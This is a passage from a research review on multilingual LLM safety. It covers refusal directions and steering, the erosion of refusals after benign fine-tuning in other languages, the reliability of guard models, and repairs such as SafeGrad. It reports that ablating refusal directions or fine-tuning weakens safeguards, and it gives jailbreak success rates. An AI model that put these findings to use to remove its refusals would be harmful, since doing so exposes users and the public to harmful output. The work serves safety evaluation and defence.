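| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, and a direction computed from one language also worked in others. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction weakened refusals in every language, and adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most. Wang and colleagues therefore call the refusal direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably.

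That condition excludes low-resource languages. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 brought compliance to zero in most languages but only halved it in Yoruba, to 28%. The direction computed from Yoruba had little effect in most other languages. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

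They attribute the remaining failures to models separating harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. They measure this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the representations of each kind of request lie close together and far from the other kind. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, which fits the explanation. But the score predicts refusals poorly, at least on this model. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

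### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated the tests with three more languages on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Bashkir, the smallest of them, is a Turkic language of Russia with about 1.1 million first-language speakers. Resource classes follow the 0-to-5 scale by Joshi and colleagues.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 |
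| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, since the English direction has some effect in every language but cannot fully make up for missing safety behaviour in the two languages with the fewest resources.

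Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian, which most models know well. Tajik did worst, even though it is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, a much larger language. Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in the Arabic script, so a related language may help mainly when the two share a script. Three languages are too few to establish this, but a team working on a language written in a different script from its larger relative should not assume that refusals will carry over from that relative.

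Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir and English directions were almost exactly perpendicular at the layer where Ivanova computed them, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. These findings are compatible because harmful Bashkir requests do not shift the representation along the English direction at that layer, but later layers still respond when a researcher adds that shift. Similarity to English also peaked at later layers for Bashkir and at earlier ones for Tajik, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that exists elsewhere.

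Ivanova also concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, whose direction clearly affected refusals in Belarusian, again despite being almost perpendicular to the English direction. The method may partly explain why directions from these languages work poorly. It first discards harmful requests that the model is not inclined to refuse, which probably leaves few Tajik examples to average.

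### How much of the English signal reaches Swahili

Cosine similarity ignores how far harmful requests shift the representation. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used a measure that includes the distance, and applied it to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. With r_en for the English refusal direction and r_t for the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the target language,

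retained share = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. In the invented example, language A retains (4 × 1 + 0 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 25% and language B retains nothing. For literal Swahili requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the numerator is 4.7303 and the denominator 17.3232, so

retained share = 4.7303 / 17.3232 × 100% = 27.3%.

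The share (0.273) equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the Swahili shift's length to the English shift's. The cosine similarity is 0.463, so the Swahili shift is about 59% as long as the English one (0.273 / 0.463) and points about 62 degrees away from it. This is a fairly weak match, though it is the best result in the study.

Oppong and colleagues started from an English collection of requests that a safe model should not simply carry out. They made the literal prompts by running these requests through Google Translate and having native speakers correct the output in each language. For the localised prompts, the native speakers rewrote the literal ones as people in their community would naturally phrase them. The table shows the retained share for both, in per cent.

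| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: literal / localised | Mistral 7B: literal / localised | Qwen 2.5 7B: literal / localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |

The share is below 10% for every language and model except Swahili in Llama. A negative share means that harmful requests shifted the representation slightly away from the English refusal direction. Because the Swahili exception appears in only one of the three models, it is better evidence about Llama than about Swahili.

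Localising the prompts lowered the share in 10 of the 12 pairs, but never by more than 3.2 points. The language matters far more than the wording, at least for changes of this size. Some changes were very small. In a Swahili request for help with opening a fake bank account, localisation replaced only the word for "fake". One Hausa rewrite changed the subject of a question from American Indians to people of Indian origin born in America.

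Localisation can expose failures that literal translation misses. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the harmful details of English requests with local groups, institutions and events. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did with generic details, but fewer than half of the behaviours that drew unsafe answers were the same in both versions.

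The main weakness of the African study is that its harmless text came from four datasets, one each for English, Twi and Amharic and one shared by Hausa and Swahili. The difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore also includes differences in subject and style between the datasets, which could lower the retained share even if no safety was lost. Translating one set of harmless requests into all four African languages would remove this doubt.

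### Recognising harm without refusing

A low retained share does not directly give a refusal rate. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusals on two of the same models in 23 languages, including two of the four African ones. It used different harmful requests, so the comparison is only rough.

| Model and language | Retained share, literal prompts (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
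|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 27.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic | −7.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Swahili | −1.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Amharic | −1.2 | 4.4 |

Llama refused more often in the language that retained more of the signal. In Qwen, Swahili and Amharic retained almost the same share of the signal, but the model refused harmful requests five times as often in Swahili as in Amharic.

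Aziz and colleagues found that, across their three models, 87.9% of harmful requests were refused in ten high-resource languages, compared with 43.9% in six low-resource ones. To check whether information about harm was still present inside the models, they computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored each request by how far its representation lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in English, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the model refuses.

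On this account, the model detects the harm but does not refuse. This also explains how separation can be good even when the retained share is small, since a short shift still separates two groups if each is compact. The negative shares are harder to reconcile with this account. Aziz and colleagues found Amharic requests well separated in Llama, whereas Oppong and colleagues found a shift in the wrong direction. The unmatched harmless text is a likely reason for the difference, and the two teams also measured different layers.

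If the refusal signal is present but too weak, strengthening it when a request is harmful should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal states, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, and added the refusal direction only when the classifier labeled a request harmful. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2% on average in the six low-resource languages, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. In Gemma 2, most of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier missed. In Qwen, about two thirds were requests that the classifier detected but the model still answered with the direction added. A weak signal therefore explains much of the problem in Gemma but leaves a good deal unexplained in Qwen.

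### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Wang, Ivanova and Aziz and their colleagues used ordinary instructions as their harmless requests, so a model could separate them from the harmful ones by topic or vocabulary. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) repeated the comparison with harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They trained a probe on English representations and tested it on nine other languages. The table gives the chance that the probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one in Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing would give 0.5.

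| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The easier test reproduced the result of Aziz and colleagues, but on the harder one the probe barely beat guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, judged by translating them back into English, yet the probe's score fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word accounts for about half of the link between the probe's score and language resources, though nine languages are too few to separate the two factors.

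So the signal that survives in Amharic may indicate little more than that a topic is alarming. Balani and Panda note that such a weak signal can still support the correction that Aziz and colleagues propose. But a team that lowers the threshold for refusing in Amharic could block many innocent questions about medicines, weapons in history or computer processes, so it should test the correction on harmless requests like these.

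Interventions provide stronger evidence that sharing matters. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced connections between the neurons that contribute to refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models refused more reliably in languages that shared more of these connections with English. Disrupting the shared connections weakened refusals far more than disrupting the same number of random ones.

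### When the model neither refuses nor helps

Wang and Ivanova and their colleagues count every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, including nonsense. Results in Somali show how much difference this makes. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, using translations that a native speaker had checked, and sorted the answers into three groups. The models refused 83 to 100% of the English requests. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali requests.

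| Model | Refused in Somali (%) | Gave relevant content (%) | Unclear (%) | Harmless requests answered on topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 6 |
| Aya 23 8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 22 |

Llama's compliance rate in Somali would be 93% by the other studies' definition, but only 12% of its answers contained anything relevant to the harmful request. Most of its answers were off topic, incoherent or in another language. The four models gave 30 relevant answers in total. Only 9 of these were in coherent Somali, all from Gemma, which handled harmless requests in Somali best.

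The same doubt applies to the 92% in Tajik. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports an attack success rate of 16% and a compliance rate of about 25%, and the gap could be wider in a language the model writes less well. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports much lower figures for Llama 3.1 8B. A guard model, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, flagged no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages. One of these was Yoruba, where Wang and colleagues measured a compliance rate of 83% for the same model. The requests differ, and a small guard model may miss harm in Yoruba, but much of the gap probably arises because the note counts unsafe answers, while Wang and colleagues count every answer that isn't a refusal.

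A low rate of unsafe answers before adaptation is no evidence that the adapted model will be safe. A model that produces nonsense in Somali gives few harmful answers because its Somali is poor, and continued pretraining is meant to improve its Somali. If that training doesn't also improve its refusals, some of the unclear answers will probably become clear and harmful.

Translation adds further uncertainty. A faulty translation can remove the harmful meaning, so that answering is harmless, or make a request so odd that the model misunderstands it. Wang and colleagues translated their prompts back into English and measured how close they were in meaning to the originals. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100, and the other languages they report scored between 82 and 91. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, which helps least with Bashkir. The African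 and Somali studies had native speakers, but in the Somali study a single person checked both the translations and the labels.

### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024. Several newer and larger models do better, but size alone does not predict which ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested recent open models with 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. The table gives the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer, as classified by another model.

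| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers in English but had the highest rate of unsafe answers after translation. Llama 3.3 was least safe in English. A team that tested only in English would therefore have overestimated Olmo's safety and underestimated Llama 3.3's. The averages combine large and small languages, so they can hide a serious failure in one language.

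Gemma 4 seems to refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines how models that can call tools respond to such requests. When Gemma 4 31B answered without calling a tool, its answers were harmful in 24.5% of cases in Igbo, a Nigerian language, and in as few as 1.7% in another language. Qwen3.5 27B gave no harmful answers without a tool in any of the seven languages tested, but it did give some after using one.

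In a joint exercise, government institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and found similar differences between the models (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). In Kiswahili (Swahili), the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their specialised parts. It is largely unknown whether the refusal direction works the same way in them as in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) points out that accounts of refusal come almost entirely from English and from dense models.

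A team choosing a base model can learn more from a small test of its own than from any of these averages. It could give each candidate 100 harmful requests in English and the target language, plus 100 harmless ones that sound alarming, and have native speakers sort the answers into refusals, real help and nonsense. If two candidates have similar language skills, the one that clearly refuses harmful requests in the target language is the better starting point. The team should also keep the results so it can later tell whether a failure was in the base model or came from its own training.

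## How harmless fine-tuning in one language changes safety in others

Training a chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training on new languages had this effect, and they warn that adapting models to African languages carries the same risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations, including that safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer or depend on a small share of the weights. Later training could then undo its effects while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact.

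Citing earlier work, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) note in *Lost in Refusal* that deliberately harmful fine-tuning in one language also weakens safety in others. A filter can remove harmful examples before training, but it lets harmless ones through. A team that trains on harmless data therefore has to check for damage to safety afterwards, and that damage may appear in a language that was not in the data.

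### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on the same content in different languages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 English requests and answers from examples in Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They checked by hand that none concerned anything harmful, then had Gemini translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

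They used LoRA to train six chat models: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. Each combination of model and language had three runs with different random seeds, first with one pass through the data and then with three. Adding the six original models and 27 models trained with other settings gives

6 × 9 × 3 × 2 + 6 + 27 = 357 models.

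The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers corrected machine translations of all 440. Each model answered the requests in English and in the language of its training data. A translation program translated the non-English answers into English, and a Mistral 7B model built for this test judged whether each answer complied with the request.

The table shows the percentage of English requests that the smallest model in each family complied with after one pass through the data.

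| Model | Before training | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples in any of these three languages more than doubled Gemma's compliance rate. Llama's compliance with the English requests rose by 4 percentage points after English training and by 16 points after Hindi training. The Hindi data contained no English requests, so training in one language weakened refusals in another.

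Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after training. Its compliance with harmful Hindi requests, for example, dropped from 42.3% to 4.8% after Hindi training. This is probably not a gain in safety, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training damaged Qwen, the smallest model in the study, so badly that it could no longer answer many requests of either kind.

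### Tests in one language can point the wrong way

The next table shows compliance with requests written in the language of the training data. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a constant, which was 8 in the main runs and 2 in a gentler version.

| Model | Portuguese: before / gentler / main (%) | Hindi: before / gentler / main (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.7 / 42.5 / 60.3 | 16.6 / 43.3 / 42.0 |
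| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.2 / 25.9 / 25.8 | 23.0 / 25.3 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7 / 47.9 / 43.0 | 42.3 / 12.6 / 4.8 |

After the main Hindi training, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests in Hindi (13.7%, down from 23.0%) and more in English (50.5%, up from 34.5%). Testing it only in Hindi would have made it look safer than before.

The larger Gemma model, Gemma 3 4B, had the opposite problem. Training it in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with English requests, but the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original did. An English test would have missed this increase and given false reassurance.

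In about two thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger factor when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested in another language than when they did both in English. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because most models initially complied less often in other languages. The same 10-point rise doubles a rate of 10% but increases a rate of 30% by only a third.

### What predicts the change

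The gentler setting reduced the damage in some cases but did not prevent it. Gemma 3 1B complied with 37 to 45% of English requests after gentler training in the three languages, compared with 66 to 77% in the main runs. It complied with Hindi requests about as often under both settings. Longer training made little difference to the English results. After five passes, compliance often fell to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to the collapse of the models' abilities.

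A fine-tuned model's score on TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU knowledge test, was a poor guide to whether it still refused harmful requests. In Gemma 3 1B, compliance with harmful English requests tended to rise with the score, but in Llama 3.2 1B it rose as the score fell. In Gemma 3 4B and both Qwen models, compliance mostly fell while the score rose or stayed level.

Irish was the only fine-tuning language that did not sharply raise Gemma 3 1B's compliance. Native speakers who checked a tenth of the training data found 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, against at most 2% in any other language. The Irish model may have changed less because it learned less from its data. The grading of its Irish answers was also uncertain, because only 74% of their translations into English kept the original meaning. The figure was also 74% for Tagalog and above 90% for the other languages.

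In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests in the training language more when that language was better resourced, with rank correlations of 0.70 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. This may be because a model has to write a language fairly well before it can comply in it. Llama, for example, answered harmful Somali requests with nonsense. None of the larger models showed a reliable correlation, and neither did any model when tested in English.

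The internal effects of fine-tuning also differed between model families. Hawkins and colleagues compared each model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, much as in computing a refusal direction, and measured how far training shifted the difference. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest shift, yet it often left compliance closest to its original level. Smaller shifts were associated with more compliance in both Llama models but with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. With only nine languages per model, these patterns are suggestive at best, but they are a reason not to substitute the size of an internal change for a safety test.

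A limited trial with larger models gave similar results. After gentler training, Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful English requests, while 8B and 14B Qwen models complied with fewer. This time, English data weakened Llama's English refusals more than Hindi data did.

A model's family is also not a reliable guide to how fine-tuning affects its safety. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in a single language. After Korean training, its rate of unsafe answers to harmful Korean requests rose from 10.7% to 44.6%. With the same learning rate, the rate rose only from 32.0% to 36.8% in Bengali and from 50.0% to 52.8% in Telugu. The instructions came from different datasets, so the difference may be due to the data as well as the languages. The Korean result still shows that a Qwen model can lose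 safety through fine-tuning, whatever happened to the ones Hawkins and colleagues trained.

### How much depends on the training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of the damage. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on Dolly in English and counted an answer to a harmful request as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. With ordinary settings, 16.0% of the answers were unsafe. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per update) and similar settings reduced this to 4.6% and slightly raised the model's score for following instructions. Averaging the weights during training, which also helped in the Basque experiments, reduced the rate to 2.7%.

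The choice of harmless data mattered at least as much. The same model gave unsafe answers 18.5% of the time after training on Alpaca, but never after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction set. Hawkins and colleagues built their data from Dolly, so other instruction sets may do less harm than theirs.

Careful settings were less effective against requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The trained Llama gave harmful answers to 57.5% of these requests with ordinary settings, 48.9% with tuned settings and 37.3% with weight averaging. Kim and colleagues tested only English, so their results don't show whether settings that preserve refusals in English also do so in Korean.

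### Korean answers change without Korean data

Nikkumbh and colleagues studied this kind of spread in Tiny Aya, a small model that many teams might adapt. It has 3.35 billion parameters and covers 70 languages (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026, *Tiny Aya*). They trained its global version with LoRA on 600 harmless instructions per language in English, Korean and Chinese, 1,800 examples in all. Then they gave it 291 harmful requests in those three languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data.

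Qwen3Guard, a guard model, labelled each answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and the researchers counted controversial and unsafe answers as flagged. They preregistered three predictions: flags would rise more in Korean than in English, a repair method called SafeGrad would reduce the Korean rise, and Swahili refusals would fall. All three predictions held in all three training runs, but the researchers already knew the outcome of one run, so only the other two tested the predictions. The study's other findings are exploratory.

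The table gives the rate for the original model and the average change in percentage points after training.

| Test language | Harmful requests: flagged answers | Harmful requests: refusals | Harmless requests: flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9 / +0.9 | 71.1 / −5.3 | 1.6 / +3.7 |
| Korean | 5.2 / +12.7 | 59.8 / −10.3 | 5.6 / +5.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6 / +4.4 | 66.3 / −8.1 | 4.8 / +7.5 |
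| Swahili | 6.2 / +0.3 | 50.9 / −9.3 | 10.4 / +2.5 |

The share of Korean answers to harmful requests that were flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The changes in English and Swahili were too small to distinguish from chance.

When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced all the Korean training data with more English and Chinese, the flagged share of Korean answers was still between 18.2% and 18.6%. So poor Korean data does not seem to be the cause, although 7 of 30 Korean examples had failed a spot check. Training on 600 examples in English alone raised the flagged share by 8.0 points, and 600 in Chinese alone raised it by 11.6. A business that trained this model only on English customer service could therefore make its Korean answers less safe.

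Flags also rose in several other languages absent from the training data, including Thai (11.7 points), Javanese (9.4) and Vietnamese (8.1). The increase was not always largest in Korean, since on a second set of harmful requests flags rose by 11.8 points in Chinese and 10.5 in Korean.

In Swahili, refusals fell by 9.3 points without a clear rise in flagged answers. The model may have replaced refusals with harmless or incoherent text, or Qwen3Guard may have missed harmful Swahili. There is some evidence that it missed harmful answers. The researchers took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, translated them into English and judged them again. This brought the total flagged share to 17.9% for the original model and 25 to 29% for the trained ones. Nobody checked the translations, and rechecking passed answers can only add flags. Still, Qwen3Guard's low figure for Swahili is poor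 evidence that the model stayed safe.

### More than general damage to the model

Tiny Aya also became worse at answering harmless instructions, with its score falling from 6.32 to 5.89 on a 7-point scale. The lost refusals could therefore have been part of general damage to the model. To test this, Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes to the weights that were as large as those from training. The random changes did not noticeably affect the rate of flagged Korean answers, while the trained changes raised it by 14.1 points in the same run. The direction of the change therefore matters as well as its size. Kim and colleagues found with Llama 2 that large enough random changes can also remove refusals.

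Next, they trained the model to summarise news in one sentence, using 400 articles in each of the three languages. The summaries improved on a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones, partly because they became shorter, but flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points. This time the guard did not flag more answers to harmless Korean requests, so a change in the guard's behaviour is less likely to explain the rise.

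Milder settings did not solve the problem for Tiny Aya. Flagged Korean answers still rose by 13.1 points with half the learning rate and by 21.0 points with half as many passes through the data. These are single runs, but they are a reason not to assume that the settings Kim and colleagues recommend for English will protect other languages.

### Guard models after fine-tuning

A guard model can misclassify answers, and the last column of the table suggests that it did so more often after fine-tuning. The guard flagged 11.1% of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests, up from 5.6%. If that increase is entirely guard error, subtracting it reduces the Korean rise on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points. This correction is rough, because the harmless requests were worded to sound dangerous and nobody read the answers. In Chinese, the flagged share rose more on harmless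 requests than on harmful ones, so the main test gives no clear evidence of added harm in that language.

Native Korean speakers then read pairs of answers to the same requests, one from the original model and one from the trained model, without knowing which was which. Three readers from outside the team each found more unsafe answers from the trained model. The sample over-represented prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed, so the researchers weighted the readers' marks to correct for this. The weighted marks gave increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% of the guard's estimate of 14.1 for that run. An author who also read answers blind saw more unsafe ones after training, but too few to establish a reliable difference. Two of the outside readers also checked 40 English requests and, like the guard, found no clear change.

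A guard can be wrong quite often and still not overstate a change. Suppose h is the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the guard flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = s × h + f × (1 − h).

If s and f stay the same after training, the flagged share changes by (s − f) times the true change. Since s − f cannot exceed 1, the flagged share can understate the true change, but it can overstate it only if s or f has changed.

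One of the author's sheets suggests that the guard raised more false alarms on the trained model's answers and also caught more of the harmful ones, though the numbers are small. Among answers the author considered safe, the guard flagged 3 of 148 from the original model and 9 of 135 from the trained one. Among those the author considered unsafe, it flagged 4 of 10 from the original model and 10 of 13 from the trained one.

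Checking a guard on the original model's answers is therefore not enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automatic judges perform worse on models they weren't validated on, and a fine-tuned model is in effect a different model. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites evidence that the style of an answer changes how often judges miss harm. The style of Tiny Aya's Korean answers did change, with a third of them reaching the length limit before training and 8% after.

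The language of the answers also affects how accurately judges score them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Qwen3Guard is reported to cover 119 languages and another guard, PolyGuard, 17, but much of the multilingual safety data behind such guards is machine-translated from English. Nikkumbh and colleagues required a guard to agree with their own labels on at least 24 of 30 answers per language. Qwen3Guard barely met this threshold in Korean and missed it in Swahili, and three other judges agreed with the labels on only 18 to 22 of the Korean answers. Shin and Hwang used two judges to score the same Swahili answers from Llama 3.1 8B before any fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B rated 55.9% of them unsafe, and Qwen3Guard 14.7%.

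Human safety labels also need checking, because readers can disagree. Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated their experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, and the share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. The author who labeled the answers saw no change, marking 83 of 150 answers from the original model unsafe and 84 from the fine-tuned model. Of three outside readers, one found no reliable difference and two found a clear rise. On 100 answers that all four had read, the author marked 57 unsafe, while the others each marked between 20 and 29. The researchers call the rise in Granite likely but not established. Readers would probably agree more often if they first discussed a few dozen examples.

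### Reading results scored only by machine

Given these findings, the direction of a large machine-scored change is more believable than its exact size. Hawkins and colleagues used an automatic grader throughout, and nobody compared its errors before and after training. Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English requests rose by 46.6 points after Hindi training. If the true rise were only 40% of that, it would be about 19 points, so it is hard to dismiss the finding that Gemma became less safe. A difference of three or four points between two languages could easily come from the grader's errors.

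The factor of 40% to 75% comes from one guard, one model and one language, so it is not a general correction. Another grader might understate a change. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise by government institutes, also concluded that automatic judges still need human oversight, particularly for subtle harm.

The easiest check is to run the same guard on answers to harmless requests before and after training. If it flags more of them after training, it has probably started to react to something besides harm, and a native speaker should read a sample of the answers. If the number of flags stays level, as it did in Korean after the summarisation training, the change on harmful requests is more credible. This check can't detect harm that the guard misses, and missed harm seems to be the greater danger in Swahili.

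### Repairing the model with its own refusals

Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two repairs, both using 47 of the original model's refusals (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese). They collected the refusals by giving the model harmful requests that they kept out of the later tests.

The simpler method adds the refusals to the training data, either once or as five copies. The second is gradient surgery, a method called SafeGrad from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the task data, g_task, and one from the refusals, g_safe. If their product g_task · g_safe is negative, improving the task would weaken the refusals. The method then removes the conflicting part:

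g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / (g_safe · g_safe)] × g_safe,

and trains with g′ + ρ × g_safe, where ρ sets the weight of the safety part.

For example, take g_task = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2). Their product is −2, so

g′ = (3, −1) − (−2 / 4) × (0, 2) = (3, 0).

The first number, which does not affect the refusals, stays the same, and the second no longer weakens them. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (3, 2). SafeGrad also replaces the usual loss on the refusals with one that compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token to the original model's. This gives more detailed guidance than copying the words of a refusal.

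The table shows averages over the two training runs that Nikkumbh and colleagues used to compare the repairs. The harmless requests are worded to sound dangerous.

| Training | Flagged Korean answers (%) | Harmless requests refused: English / Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 9.6 / 7.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 | 6.0 / 5.6 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 / 7.2 |
| Refusals added once | 8.4 | 14.8 / 9.4 |
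| Refusals added five times | 6.2 | 15.0 / 10.6 |

Both methods removed most of the rise in flagged Korean answers, and neither clearly affected the task score. Adding five copies of the refusals brought flagged answers closest to the original level, but the model then refused 15% of harmless English requests, compared with about 10% with SafeGrad. Adding one copy made the model refuse almost as many harmless English requests as adding five, and reduced flagged answers no more than SafeGrad did, so it seems to have little advantage over either alternative.

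The 2.7-point gap in flagged Korean answers between five copies and SafeGrad is less certain than the gap in refusals. Nobody read the repaired models' answers, and the guard may be biased toward the explicit refusals that mixing teaches. The 47 refusals also came from the same collection as the test requests. Both methods still removed most of the Korean rise on the second set of harmful requests, which came from a different source.

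SafeGrad's gradient surgery may have contributed little here. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two gradients when the task data was entirely harmless, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. Much of the benefit for Tiny Aya probably came simply from training on the refusals, which both methods do. SafeGrad is more useful when some of the task data is harmful. When a quarter of Gemma 3 4B's training examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 37.5% of harmful test requests if safety examples were mixed into the training data, and to 4.2% if it was trained with SafeGrad.

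SafeGrad can make models refuse more harmless requests. On Granite, it raised the refusal rate for harmless English requests from 9.6% to between 22% and 25%. It also increased training time for Tiny Aya by about 14% and is harder to implement correctly. Nikkumbh and colleagues found a bug in the software they used, since fixed, that could turn SafeGrad into ordinary fine-tuning without warning.

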